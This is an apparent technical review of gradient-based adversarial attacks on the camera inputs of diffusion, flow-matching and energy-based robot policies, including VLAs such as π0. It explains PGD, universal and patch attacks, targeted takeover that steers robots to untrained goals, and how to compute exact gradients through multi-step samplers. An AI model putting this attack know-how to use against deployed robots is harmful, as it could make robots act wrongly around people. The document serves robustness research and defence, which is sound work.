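# How well diffusion and energy-based robot policies withstand gradient attacks on their observations

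## How these policies choose actions, and what a gradient attack on them is

A robot policy is a learned function that turns a robot's observations, mostly camera images and joint positions, into actions. Many current policies either start with random numbers and refine them step by step into a short motion plan, or score many candidate actions and keep the best one. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the output of these policies badly wrong, as they can for other networks that process images. Anyone who has a policy's weights can use its gradients to find such changes. Whether repeated refinement protects a robot from altered images, or only makes the gradients harder to compute, depends on how the refinement works and where the image enters it.

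Refinement is common among the newest robot models. *ActionCache* (2026) notes that many vision-language-action models (VLAs, large robot policies built on a vision-language model) generate actions by diffusion, particularly its close relative flow matching. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists π0, π0.5, GR00T N1, SmolVLA and X-VLA as flow-matching models, and *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached a flow-matching action generator to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. Some models use no refinement loop. Among the four action generators in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), for example, FAST outputs actions as discrete tokens and OFT predicts them by direct regression. Energy-based policies, which search for the lowest-scoring action, seem to be rarer, though *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*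 (2025) applied one to driving.

### Learning from demonstrations

Diffusion, flow-matching and energy-based policies usually learn by behaviour cloning. Someone steers the robot through a task many times, the recordings pair each observation with the action that followed, and training adjusts a network to reproduce those actions. Training uses no reward signal or trial and error. The simplest version minimises the squared distance between the network's action and the recorded one, averaged over all the recordings.

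Squared distance works badly when people act differently in the same situation, because the single answer with the smallest average error is the mean of their actions. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* gives the example of a junction where half the drivers turn left and half turn right, so the mean is straight ahead. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that has to push a T-shaped block from behind. It can go round the block on either side, but the mean of the two routes runs into it. A related problem arises where the right action changes abruptly. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) showed on simple one-dimensional functions that networks that output the action directly fill in every value between the two sides of a jump, including values no demonstrator chose.

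Generative policies avoid the averaging by representing a whole distribution over actions and drawing one sample from it. Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks, and they cite their policy's ability to handle several correct actions as one of the main reasons. The effect of that ability is hard to isolate because their policy also predicted sequences of actions and controlled positions, whereas the earlier methods controlled velocities. Their ablations found that both choices mattered.

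In each query, the policy outputs a sequence of actions called an action chunk. The robot executes some of them, and then the policy runs again on a new image. Like sampling, chunking helps by committing the robot to one route, in this case for the duration of the chunk. If the policy drew each action separately, one could belong to the left-hand route and the next to the right-hand route, and the arm would jitter between them. Very long chunks make the robot slow to react, and Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions per query worked best on most of their tasks. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) predicts 50 actions at a time and executes 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot, so it runs a new query every 0.8 or 0.5 seconds. Yu and colleagues predict 16 actions and execute 8 on one standard set of simulated tasks.

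An attacker who alters one image influences everything the arm does until the next query. But the next query uses a new image and new random numbers, so a single bad chunk of actions may do no lasting harm. Published attacks therefore alter every image in a trial.

### Three samplers

The procedure that produces an action at run time is the sampler. In a diffusion policy, training takes a recorded action chunk, adds Gaussian noise to it, and asks a network to predict the noise. At run time the policy starts from pure noise $A^K$ and removes a little of it at a time. The standard update, known as DDPM, is

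$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predictor, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule that depends on the step $k$. Each step subtracts some of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and rescales the result. The robot executes the final chunk, $A^0$, typically after about 100 steps. A variant called DDIM can leave out the fresh noise, so the result depends only on the starting noise and the observation. It also needs far fewer steps. Chi and colleagues used 10 steps on their real robots, which cut the delay to 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

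Flow matching replaces the noise predictor with a velocity. Training blends a recorded chunk $A$ with Gaussian noise $z$ in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, giving $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)z$, and teaches a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from noise to data, $A - z$. At run time the policy begins at $\tau = 0$ with pure noise and takes small steps along the predicted direction:

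$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

This is the Euler method for solving a differential equation, and it involves no randomness after the starting noise. Black and colleagues take ten steps of size 0.1, and Yu and colleagues take four. Two differences in notation matter when comparing the papers. The π0 paper gives the training target as $z - A$, which has the wrong sign for its own update rule; Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, and Yu and colleagues give the target with the correct sign. Papers also differ in which way time runs, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) counts from 1 at the noise end down to 0. Under either numbering, "early" steps are those near pure noise and "late" steps are those near the finished action.

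An energy-based policy generates nothing directly. Its network takes an observation and a candidate action and returns one number, the energy, and the policy's output is the candidate with the lowest energy:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a}\, E_\theta(o,a)$$

Florence and colleagues introduced this approach to behaviour cloning under the name implicit behavioural cloning (IBC). Training compares a recorded action with counter-examples for the same observation and lowers the recorded action's energy relative to theirs. If two actions are equally good, the energy surface has a minimum at each. The formula doesn't specify how to find the lowest point, and the usual search draws random candidates and narrows them down without using gradients.

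Noise prediction and energy minimisation are closer than they look. Any energy defines a probability distribution, $p(a\mid o) = e^{-E(o,a)}/Z(o)$, in which $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to the action. $Z$ does not depend on the action, so it drops out:

$$\nabla_a \log p(a\mid o) = -\nabla_a E(o,a)$$

The left-hand side is the score of the distribution, and Chi and colleagues point out that a noise predictor approximates the negative score. So $\epsilon_\theta$ approximates $\nabla_a E$ up to scale, and a DDPM update is a noisy step downhill on an energy surface that the network never computes explicitly.

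A simplified version of an example in their paper shows where the scale comes from. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action $a^*$ in a given situation. After training adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the noisy actions form a bell curve around $a^*$, and the gradient of its energy is $(a-a^*)/\sigma_k^2$. The best possible noise predictor returns $(a-a^*)/\sigma_k$, which is this gradient multiplied by $\sigma_k$. Each step therefore has its own energy surface, determined by the distribution of actions with that step's noise added. Early surfaces are broad and smooth, and separate valleys for "left" and "right" appear only as the noise shrinks.

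A flow-matching network's output carries the same information in a different form. The blending formula gives $A^\tau - \tau(A - z) = z$, so subtracting $\tau$ times the velocity from the noisy chunk recovers the noise. Results about one family are therefore often relevant to the other, although the number of steps and whether fresh noise is added can still make a practical difference.

In all of these formulas the image sits inside $o$, and $o$ appears at every step. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, write the whole sampler as a chain. With $R_k$ for the update that turns $A^k$ into $A^{k-1}$,

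$$A^0 = R_1(R_2(\cdots R_K(A^K, o)\cdots, o), o)$$

An encoder turns the image into a set of features once per query, and all $K$ steps read those same features, an arrangement called conditioning. Black and colleagues timed π0 with three cameras on a consumer graphics card. Processing the images and the rest of the observation took 46 milliseconds, and then all ten action steps together took 27 milliseconds. The sampler adds noise only to the action, so a perturbation that distorts the features distorts them identically at every step, and denoising the action does not remove it from the image.

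The sampler and the attacker use different gradients. The sampler uses the gradient with respect to the *action* to move the action downhill on the energy surface for a given image. The attacker uses the gradient with respect to the *image* to find how changing the pixels would change that surface and the action the sampler reaches. Designers sometimes freeze the vision part of the model, as Yu and colleagues do. This stops training from updating those weights, but an attacker can still compute gradients through them.

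### The attack

The attacks covered here are white-box, meaning the attacker has the policy's weights and can compute its gradients on a separate copy. At run time the attacker can change only the pixels, not the weights, training data, joint readings or language instruction. This separates these attacks from backdoors, where someone tampers with the training. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, also distinguish a grey-box attacker, who knows the algorithm and architecture but has to train a substitute model, and a black-box attacker, who computes the change on a different algorithm and hopes it carries over. White-box access is the most demanding test of a policy, and it is realistic wherever developers publish their weights.

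The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it for image classifiers. Applied to a policy $\pi_\theta$, it builds up a change $\delta$ to the image by repeating

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,L(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,a)\right)$$

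The loss $L$ measures how far the policy's output is from a good action $a$. Its gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to make the output worse. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\eta$. Clipping then pulls back any value that has moved beyond the limit, and a second clip keeps the image within the valid range of 0 to 1.

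The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and a robustness figure means little without it. It is unrelated to the noise predictor $\epsilon_\theta$. Kalra and colleagues use 16/256 (0.0625) as their main setting, which is 16 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. They describe the change as barely perceptible at the smallest budgets they tried and increasingly visible towards the largest, 0.125.

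PGD owes its standing to evidence that it works reliably. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that it reached almost the same loss nearly every time. They conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. But the evidence for its reliability came from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, which always return the same answer for the same image. A diffusion policy can return a different action on each run, and its gradient has to pass back through dozens of steps. Much of the dispute over these policies is about whether PGD is still reliable under those conditions.

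Attackers also differ in when they compute the perturbation. A per-frame attack runs PGD on each image while the robot is working, which tailors the perturbation to that image but must finish between one query and the next. A universal perturbation is one fixed $\delta$ that the attacker computes beforehand to maximise the average loss over many recorded observations, then adds to every image. Adding it at run time requires no gradient computation and no access to the weights. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea, finding single faint patterns that fool a classifier on most natural photographs.

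Both of these attacks assume control over the camera's data stream, but a patch attack does not. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) confined the change to a small region and removed the limit on how much the pixels inside it could change, producing a patch that an attacker can print and place in the scene. Chen and colleagues optimise such patches under random shifts, rotations and changes of scale so that they keep working as the view changes. Tae and Lee put theirs on the robot's gripper, where it covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image and stays in the same place in the image however the arm moves. Success rates for patches and the other attacks are not directly comparable, because patches are limited in area and the other attacks are limited in how much they change each pixel's brightness.

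The loss depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack only has to make the robot fail. Chen and colleagues define it as maximising the squared distance between the policy's output on the altered image and a known good chunk, which they take from the policy's own output on the clean image or from the demonstrations. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a bad chunk in advance, such as "always move left", and minimises the distance between the policy's output and that chunk.

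The untargeted objective is less suited to these policies than to image classifiers, because a different action may be just as good, while any change to a correct label is an error. If the clean image sends the arm around the left of the block and the altered image sends it around the right, the measured distance is large but the robot still completes the task. A large change in the action is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack. A better measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, with and without the attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of tasks solved without the attack that the robot fails under attack.

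### The test tasks

Nearly all the measurements come from simulation, and the same few tasks recur. Lift, Can and Square belong to the robomimic benchmark, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Recent work such as *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) still uses them.

- Lift: grasp a small cube and raise it off the table.
- Can: move a soda can from a large bin into a smaller one.
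- Square: pick up a square nut and fit it over an upright peg, which takes precise alignment.
- Push-T: push a T-shaped block onto a marked target with a round fingertip. The score is the share of the target that the block covers, so it is not a success rate.
- LIBERO: a collection of 130 tasks with written instructions, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*. Attack studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks: Spatial (choose the right one of two identical bowls), Object (a new object each time), Goal (one scene, different goals) and Long (tasks with a longer horizon).

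The effect of an attack can be measured only on tasks that the policy can solve without one. With camera images and skilled demonstrators, the best diffusion policies of Chi and colleagues succeeded in 98 to 100% of trials on Lift, Can and Square. The published average for π0 on LIBERO, reprinted by Yu and colleagues, is 94.2%. IBC, an energy-based policy, did worse in the same comparison by Chi and colleagues. Its best results were 94% on Lift, 8% on Can and 3% on Square, with a score of 0.75 on Push-T. Because IBC rarely succeeds on Can or Square even without an attack, a small drop on those tasks is not evidence of robustness, and its robustness is better judged on Lift and Push-T.

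## Why repeated denoising might resist a perturbed image, and why it might not

Unlike a policy that outputs its action in a single pass, a sampler revises the action ten or a hundred times, so the later steps could plausibly undo some of the damage from an altered image. Researchers have suggested that the sampler's random noise helps, that each step pulls the action back towards what the demonstrators did, and that executing long chunks of actions gives the attacker fewer opportunities. Only the pull towards demonstrated actions has much supporting evidence, and it adjusts the action without repairing the image.

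### Random noise in the sampler

Kalra and colleagues attacked five kinds of policy with universal perturbations and found that IBC and the diffusion policy kept more of their success on Lift than the two oldest direct methods did. They conjecture that the difference comes from randomness in how IBC and the diffusion policy select actions. IBC draws random candidate actions, and a DDPM sampler starts from random noise and adds more as it denoises. An attacker tunes the perturbation against one set of random numbers, but the policy draws a different set at run time.

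The randomness in denoising can protect the robot only if it changes the final action a good deal, and on the usual benchmarks it seems not to. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested flow-matching policies with ordinary Gaussian starting noise, with the starting noise set to zero, and with the actions from 64 noise draws averaged. Setting the noise to zero left the success rate at 0.97 on Push-T and lowered it from 0.80 to 0.78 on Tool-Hang, a high-precision assembly task. Averaging the actions gave 0.95 and 0.76.

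Those figures come from clean images and from a sampler that adds no noise after the start, so they don't rule out some benefit from DDPM's fresh noise. But that noise is independent of the image and averages to zero, so it spreads the actions around some centre, while the attack moves the centre. If the noise shifts the gripper a few millimetres either way and the altered image shifts it five centimetres to the left, every draw still ends up well to the left. Noise could also make a perturbation harder to find by making the attacker's gradients vary from run to run, but an attacker can average them over several draws.

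### Correction towards learned actions

Each denoising step moves the action towards actions that were likely in training. If an altered image pushes the action away from anything the demonstrators did, later steps might bring it back.

Pan and colleagues studied why generative policies beat direct regression on a few precise tasks. They nudged the robot off the demonstrated paths and measured how much of each predicted action lay outside the space spanned by the demonstrators' actions at neighbouring states. Regression and flow matching had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, but the flow policy's actions strayed less from that space. The same was true of a simpler policy that takes two refinement steps and isn't designed to represent a distribution. A one-step policy trained with noise showed no such benefit, which suggests that the benefit comes from refinement. On Push-T,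 extra sampling steps turned plans that ran straight into the block into plans that went round its side. Nobody knows why refinement has this effect; they tried a simple explanation based on linear models, but it didn't suffice.

They also measured how strongly the action changes when the observation changes a little. For image-based Push-T, the figure was 0.20 for flow matching and 0.55 for regression. For Tool-Hang, the figures were 1.37 and 1.65. Flow matching's lower sensitivity is probably the best argument for some inherent resistance, but they reached the nearby observations by making small random changes to the robot's movements, and averaged the results over 100 states. PGD searches for the worst pattern of pixels, including patterns that no real scene would produce, and a network that is insensitive to ordinary changes can still be very sensitive to a few unusual ones.

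*RobustVLA* (2025) compares π0, which generates actions by flow matching, with π0-FAST, which generates them as a series of discrete tokens. The two share a pre-trained backbone. As perturbations to the observations and actions grew stronger, π0's success rate fell less, and the paper credits diffusion-based policies with "stronger intrinsic robustness". Since the two models also represent actions differently, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from repeated correction.

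A bigger weakness is that an action can be typical of the demonstrations and still be wrong for the scene. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), a diffusion policy given photographs of cats and dogs still output an action sequence from its training data. The paper hypothesizes that the policy in effect finds the training image whose features are closest to those of the current image and replays the actions paired with it. If that is right, an attacker only has to move the features close to those of another training image. The sampler will then produce a smooth motion that belongs to a different situation, such as closing the gripper before it has reached the cube. Repeated denoising makes the robot less likely to thrash about, but it doesn't prevent other mistakes.

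### Fewer queries per trial

A policy that executes more of each chunk makes fewer queries in a trial, which might give an altered image fewer chances to do harm. Kalra and colleagues proposed this in the first version of their paper, from February 2025, and tested it on Lift with an untargeted universal attack. The policy always predicted 16 actions per query, and they varied the number the robot executed, called the action horizon. The paper's introduction confusingly refers to the "prediction horizon" instead, which is fixed at 16 in the figure. The results appear only as curves, so the size of any effect is hard to estimate, and a later version of the paper omits the experiment.

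Whether fewer queries should help depends on how reliably the perturbation works. Suppose a trial lasts 192 actions and each query has an independent 5% chance of producing a chunk bad enough to ruin it. Executing 8 actions per query means 24 queries and a 71% chance of failure, while executing 16 means 12 queries and a 46% chance. But if the perturbation works on almost every image, a few queries are as bad as many. A universal perturbation is present in every image, so every action still comes from an altered image. Executing more actions per query also lets a bad chunk run longer before the policy gets a new image and a chance to recover.

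Any such benefit would come from chunking, not denoising, because a direct policy that outputs 16 actions at once would have it too.

### Cleaning the action leaves the image altered

The main argument against inherent resistance is that denoising removes noise from the action, while the attack changes the image conditioning, which stays the same at every step. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, argue that the denoising process therefore cannot correct the bias and that the bias steers it. Kalra and colleagues make much the same point in the later version of their paper, although that version also contains their conjecture about randomness. They argue that a fixed perturbation affects the whole denoising chain coherently, so the resulting actions shift in a consistent way.

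A one-dimensional example makes the argument concrete. Let $o$ be the action that the clean image calls for and $\delta$ the amount by which the attack shifts it. The sampler starts from random noise $a_0$, and each step closes 30% of the gap between the current action and the one the altered image calls for:

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.3\,(o + \delta - a)$$

After $N$ steps the action is

$$a_N = 0.7^N a_0 + (1 - 0.7^N)(o + \delta)$$

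After 3 steps, 34.3% of the initial noise remains and 65.7% of $\delta$ has reached the action. After 10 steps, the figures are 2.8% and 97.2%. The two percentages always add up to 100, so each step that removes noise also brings more of the attack into the action.

The effect of $\delta$ survives denoising because $\delta$ is present at every step. If it were present only at the first of the ten steps, the other nine would shrink its contribution to 1.2%. Denoising is good at removing an error that enters only at the start, such as the initial noise.

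This is also why results about purifying images don't carry over to diffusion policies, which don't denoise their camera images. Diffusion models can defend image classifiers by cleaning the attacked image itself. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) studies, the defender adds random noise to the incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier. The added noise can mask the perturbation, and the denoiser then removes both.

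Even denoising the image may not fully remove an adversarial perturbation. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) trained a denoiser on 100,000 photographs of faces and found that it did not fully restore images with small amounts of added noise. Typical adversarial perturbations are smaller than the noise in that test, so the paper predicts that diffusion models will have trouble removing them completely. Researchers have also broken several purification defences with attacks designed against them.

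Diffusion models seem to need separate training to handle corrupted conditioning. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) presents a method that learns a refined substitute for the unreliable condition, then adds noise to that substitute during training so that the denoiser learns to handle errors in it. One of the tests was Push-T with distorted camera images. Those distortions were not gradient attacks, but if the ordinary sampler could correct for a bad condition by itself, such a method would have little to improve.

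### How far real samplers shrink their starting noise

The example assumes that the sampler steadily shrinks the starting noise. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in two large flow-matching policies in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper about an attacker who corrupts the model's stored weights. They wanted to know why flow-matching models took roughly 100 to 300 flipped bits to fail when other models took 1 to 5. They changed the starting noise slightly in a random direction and measured how much the action changed. The change in the action was 0.16 to 0.38 times the size of the change in the noise for π0, and 0.04 to 0.22 times for π0.5, so both samplers greatly shrink small differences in their starting noise.

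Gao and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It compares only the two ends of the process, so it does not establish that differences shrink at every step. The ratios also do not predict which model is harder to break. A single flipped bit did more immediate damage to π0.5's actions, yet π0.5 took more flips to fail at its tasks. The experiment changed only the noise, so it does not measure how the same samplers respond to a changed image.

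This kind of shrinkage is called contraction. A sampler is contracting if, under the same observation, the paths from any two starting points converge exponentially. Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026) show in *Contractive Diffusion Policies* that ordinary diffusion samplers don't always have this property, because the learned part of the update can push neighbouring actions apart. Adding a training penalty to discourage this often improved their policies, especially when training data was limited, but too strong a penalty risks merging distinct actions into one. Their analysis keeps the observation fixed and leaves the effect of changing it to future work.

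One might still hope that a strongly contracting sampler would dampen a changed image as well. A bound that Gao and colleagues prove for altered weights helps here, because an altered image, like an altered weight, disturbs the velocity at every step. If the sampler contracts at rate $\mu$ throughout, it multiplies a difference in the starting noise by at most $e^{-\mu}$. It multiplies a disturbance that is present all the way through by at most

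$$C(\mu) = \frac{1 - e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

With $\mu = 3$ these factors are 5% and 32%, so contraction reduces a persistent disturbance much less than it reduces the noise. Even the 32% overstates the protection against an attack on the image. In a continuous version of the one-dimensional example, the velocity is $\mu(o + \delta - a)$, so the attack disturbs it by $\mu\delta$. Multiplying by $C(\mu)$ gives $(1 - e^{-\mu})\delta$, which is 95% of $\delta$. A stronger pull dampens disturbances more, but it also makes the velocity depend more strongly on the image, and the two effects cancel. Contraction would help only if the network's response to the image did not grow with it, and nobody seems to have measured this under attack.

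### When there are two good actions

The linear example assumes a pull of the same strength at every step, whereas in a real policy the deviation an attack causes can shrink and then grow back during denoising. It also takes the action shift $\delta$ as given, but an attacker has to produce that shift through an image encoder, which may amplify some pixel changes enormously and suppress others. Most importantly, the example assumes only one target.

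Suppose an image allows two actions, −1 for left and +1 for right, with equal probability, and a perfectly trained flow-matching policy starts from standard Gaussian noise. In one dimension the sampler's paths cannot cross, so every starting value below 0 goes left and every value above 0 goes right. If an attack changes the probabilities to 30% left and 70% right, the dividing line moves from 0 to about −0.52. The fifth of runs that start between those two values switch from −1 to +1, and the rest end at the same action as before.

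On any one run, the perturbation therefore either has no effect or changes the plan completely, and the final action is always one that the demonstrators used. This can look like resistance because most runs are unaffected. A change of plan can also be harmless, if both routes lead around the block. The attack does harm when it makes the robot more likely to choose an action that is wrong for the scene in front of it.

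It is unclear how often real policies are in this situation. Chi and colleagues saw the ability to represent several good actions as a main strength of diffusion policies, but Pan and colleagues did not find distinct groups of actions. They sampled many actions for the same observation in states where they most expected to see two options, including Push-T with the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, and each time the samples formed a single cluster. They argue that demonstrations are so sparse, relative to the number of possible observations, that the training data rarely include two conflicting actions for nearly the same image. In their account, the policy instead learns to switch quickly from one route to the other as the image changes. They tested flow matching on single tasks and leave open whether large multi-task models behave the same way.

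If the choice of route depends on small differences in the image and hardly at all on the noise, that is bad news for robustness, since the image is the part the attacker controls. For action distributions with a single peak, Pan and colleagues do prove that the sampler adds little sensitivity of its own:

$$\lVert \nabla_o \pi(z,o) \rVert \le L\sqrt{1 + \kappa^{-1}}$$

Here $z$ is the starting noise, $L$ is the most that the velocity can change per unit of change in the observation, and $\kappa$ increases as the distribution becomes more sharply peaked. When $\kappa$ is large, the action is at most about as sensitive to the image as the velocity network is. But $L$ can be very large, and the bound does not apply to a distribution with two peaks.

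### The same attack under three samplers

Yin and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the sampler matters. For each of four tasks, they trained policies with DDPM, DDIM and flow matching. They then optimised patches to push the predicted action chunk in a chosen direction, computing gradients through the whole sampler. The patches covered a quarter of the image and could change each pixel value by up to 64/255 (about 0.25), which is plainly visible and four times the main budget of Kalra and colleagues. They tested each patch on 300 held-out observations, counting how often the average action moved in the intended direction compared with the clean image. A patch with no systematic effect would score about 50%.

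| Sampler | Push-T | Drone delivery (simulated) | Indoor navigation (simulated) | Corridor navigation (physical robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 100 steps | 98.5% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| DDIM, 3–8 steps | 99.0% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Flow matching | 99.2% | 100.0% | 70.3% | 97.3% |

A hundred denoising steps with fresh noise at each gave no more protection than a few deterministic ones. On the three simulated tasks, the samplers' 95% confidence intervals overlap. On the physical robot, however, the flow-matching policy was much more vulnerable to attack than the other two, but the policies were trained separately, so the difference could come from the training. The paper is inconsistent in two places, though neither changes the overall pattern. An appendix gives 10 steps for the drone's DDPM run, while the main results give 100. The appendix's direction-by-direction figures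 for simulated navigation also average about 75 to 76% for DDIM and flow matching, rather than the reported 69 to 70%.

On Push-T they also varied the number of DDIM steps used while optimising the patch. The average shift in the intended direction was 52.3 pixels with one step, 140.4 with three and 151.7 with 20, on a workspace 512 pixels wide. They conclude that the denoising chain does not weaken the attack. But since they varied the steps used to optimise the patch, the result mainly shows that an attacker gains little from computing gradients through a longer sampler. The comparison between 100-step DDPM and short DDIM is better evidence about the sampler running on the robot.

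The curve is nearly flat, unlike in the one-dimensional example, where going from 3 steps to 10 raised the attack's share from 65.7% to 97.2%. With fewer steps, the example stops early, while DDIM takes larger steps and still covers the whole path from noise to action. If three steps in the example each closed 69.5% of the gap, they would remove as much noise as the original ten and pass on the same 97.2% of $\delta$.

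Yin and colleagues also tested the role of randomness by optimising a patch against 1, 4 or 8 noise draws at once. If the noise were hindering the attack, averaging over more draws should have produced a stronger patch, but the shift stayed at 139 to 141 pixels. They used deterministic DDIM, so the test covers the starting noise but not the fresh noise that DDPM adds during denoising.

A shifted action is weak evidence of a failed task, but these shifts were large enough to affect the outcome. In closed-loop trials, human operators switched between patches as the robot moved and steered it to a goal it had not been trained to reach, succeeding in all 40 attempts per task. Their corrections were important, because on Push-T the robot drifted off course when a single patch stayed in place throughout. Even on the physical robot, the researchers inserted the patches into the camera's data stream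 and did not place printed ones in the scene. On Push-T, cutting the perturbation budget from 64/255 to 16/255 reduced the shift from 146.1 pixels to 13.4. The results refute the idea that denoising removes the attack, but they do not show whether a direct policy would have moved further under the same patch, because every policy tested was a diffusion or flow-matching policy.

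## Computing gradients through a multi-step sampler

PGD requires computing how the final action chunk changes when the pixels change. If a policy outputs its action in one pass, this takes a single backward pass through the network. In a multi-step sampler, the image influences the action at every step, so the attacker has to add up the effects from all the steps. Standard software can do this, but memory limits, random noise and programming errors often distort the gradients, and an attack with distorted gradients makes a policy look more robust than it is.

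Researchers have studied these problems most closely in purification, where a diffusion model cleans images for a classifier. Their findings apply only partly to robot policies, because a purifier normally takes in the image only once, at the start.

### A sum over steps

Each denoising step has the form $A^{k-1} = R_k(A^k, o)$, from pure noise $A^K$ to the finished chunk $A^0$. The image affects $A^{k-1}$ directly, because the step reads $o$, and indirectly, because $A^k$ already depends on $o$. The chain rule adds the two effects:

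$$\frac{dA^{k-1}}{do} = B_k + J_k\,\frac{dA^k}{do}, \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial o}, \quad J_k = \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial A^k}$$

$J_k$ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the step's output changes per unit change in each number of the incoming action. The starting noise does not depend on the image, so $dA^K/do = 0$. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$\frac{dA^0}{do} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{k-1}\, B_k$$

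Each step's direct effect is multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps after it. The last step, $k=1$, has no steps after it, so its direct effect counts in full. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same sum for anything that a diffusion model uses at every step, such as its weights or a text prompt. If $o$ stands for the encoder's features, multiplying by the encoder's Jacobian gives the derivative with respect to the pixels.

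In the one-dimensional example, each step closes 30% of the gap, so $B_k = 0.3$ and $J_k = 0.7$. Step $k$ therefore contributes $0.3 \times 0.7^{k-1}$ to the gradient. Over ten steps, the last ($k=1$) contributes 0.3 and the first ($k=10$) about 0.012. The total is 0.972, and the last three steps supply about two-thirds of it. The early steps of a contracting sampler thus contribute little to the gradient, which is correct because the later steps overwrite most of what the early ones did.

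### Vanishing and exploding gradients

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists three obstacles to attacking purification: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory and randomness. Vanishing gradients are a much smaller problem for policies. When the image enters only at the start, as in purification, the gradient is a single product of all the Jacobians. With $J = 0.7$, that product is 0.028 after ten steps and about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ after a hundred. A policy's gradient in the same example approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, because the last few steps also take the image as input.

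Even in purification, problems attributed to vanishing gradients may have come from other errors. Kang and colleagues added a second loss at intermediate steps to work around vanishing gradients. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) later repeated that attack in *DiffBreak* with carefully checked gradients. Against DiffPure, a well-known purification defence, classification accuracy under attack was 39.45% with or without the extra loss. On a larger image dataset, the extra loss weakened the attack by 9.4 percentage points.

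Gradients can explode when each step pushes neighbouring actions apart. If $J = 1.3$, the first of ten steps contributes about 3.2 to the gradient, while the last contributes 0.3. With a hundred steps, the first contributes about 57 billion. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so scaling the whole gradient up doesn't matter, but the attack suffers when one step or one noise draw outweighs all the others.

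For π0, neither problem looks severe. The shrinkage of the starting noise that Gao and colleagues measured reflects the full product $J_1 \cdots J_K$ and averages 9 to 17% per step. But they used random directions, so they could have missed a few directions in which the gradient explodes.

### Memory and checkpointing

To multiply by a step's Jacobian, the software needs the network's activations, the intermediate values from the forward pass. By default it keeps them for every step until the backward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports memory use of up to 25 GB for five denoising steps of a 2 GB image model. When Kang and colleagues tested batches of 16 small images, storing every step's activations exhausted the memory of a workstation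 graphics card before 30 steps.

Gradient checkpointing removes the growth by computing some things twice. The attacker runs the sampler once and keeps only the intermediate chunks $A^K, \ldots, A^0$. The backward pass begins with $g = \nabla_{A^0} L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the finished action, and a running total $h = 0$. Going from the last step to the first, it re-runs each step from the stored $A^k$, this time with activations, and updates

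$$h \leftarrow h + B_k^{\top} g, \qquad g \leftarrow J_k^{\top} g$$

with both updates using the old value of $g$. It then discards that step's activations. At the end, $h$ is the gradient with respect to the image features, and one backward pass through the encoder turns it into a gradient for the pixels. The result is exact, and the extra cost is one more forward run of the sampler. Kang and colleagues found that memory stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. *DIA* (2025) uses the same step-by-step calculation on chains of DDIM steps in image models.

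Memory limits offer current policies little protection. Storing the intermediate chunks takes almost no memory, since fifty actions of seven numbers each make only 350 numbers per step. Gao and colleagues computed gradients through all ten steps of π0, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters, on a single data-centre GPU. Chen and colleagues ran end-to-end attacks through a full DDPM sampler on one consumer GPU, though slowly.

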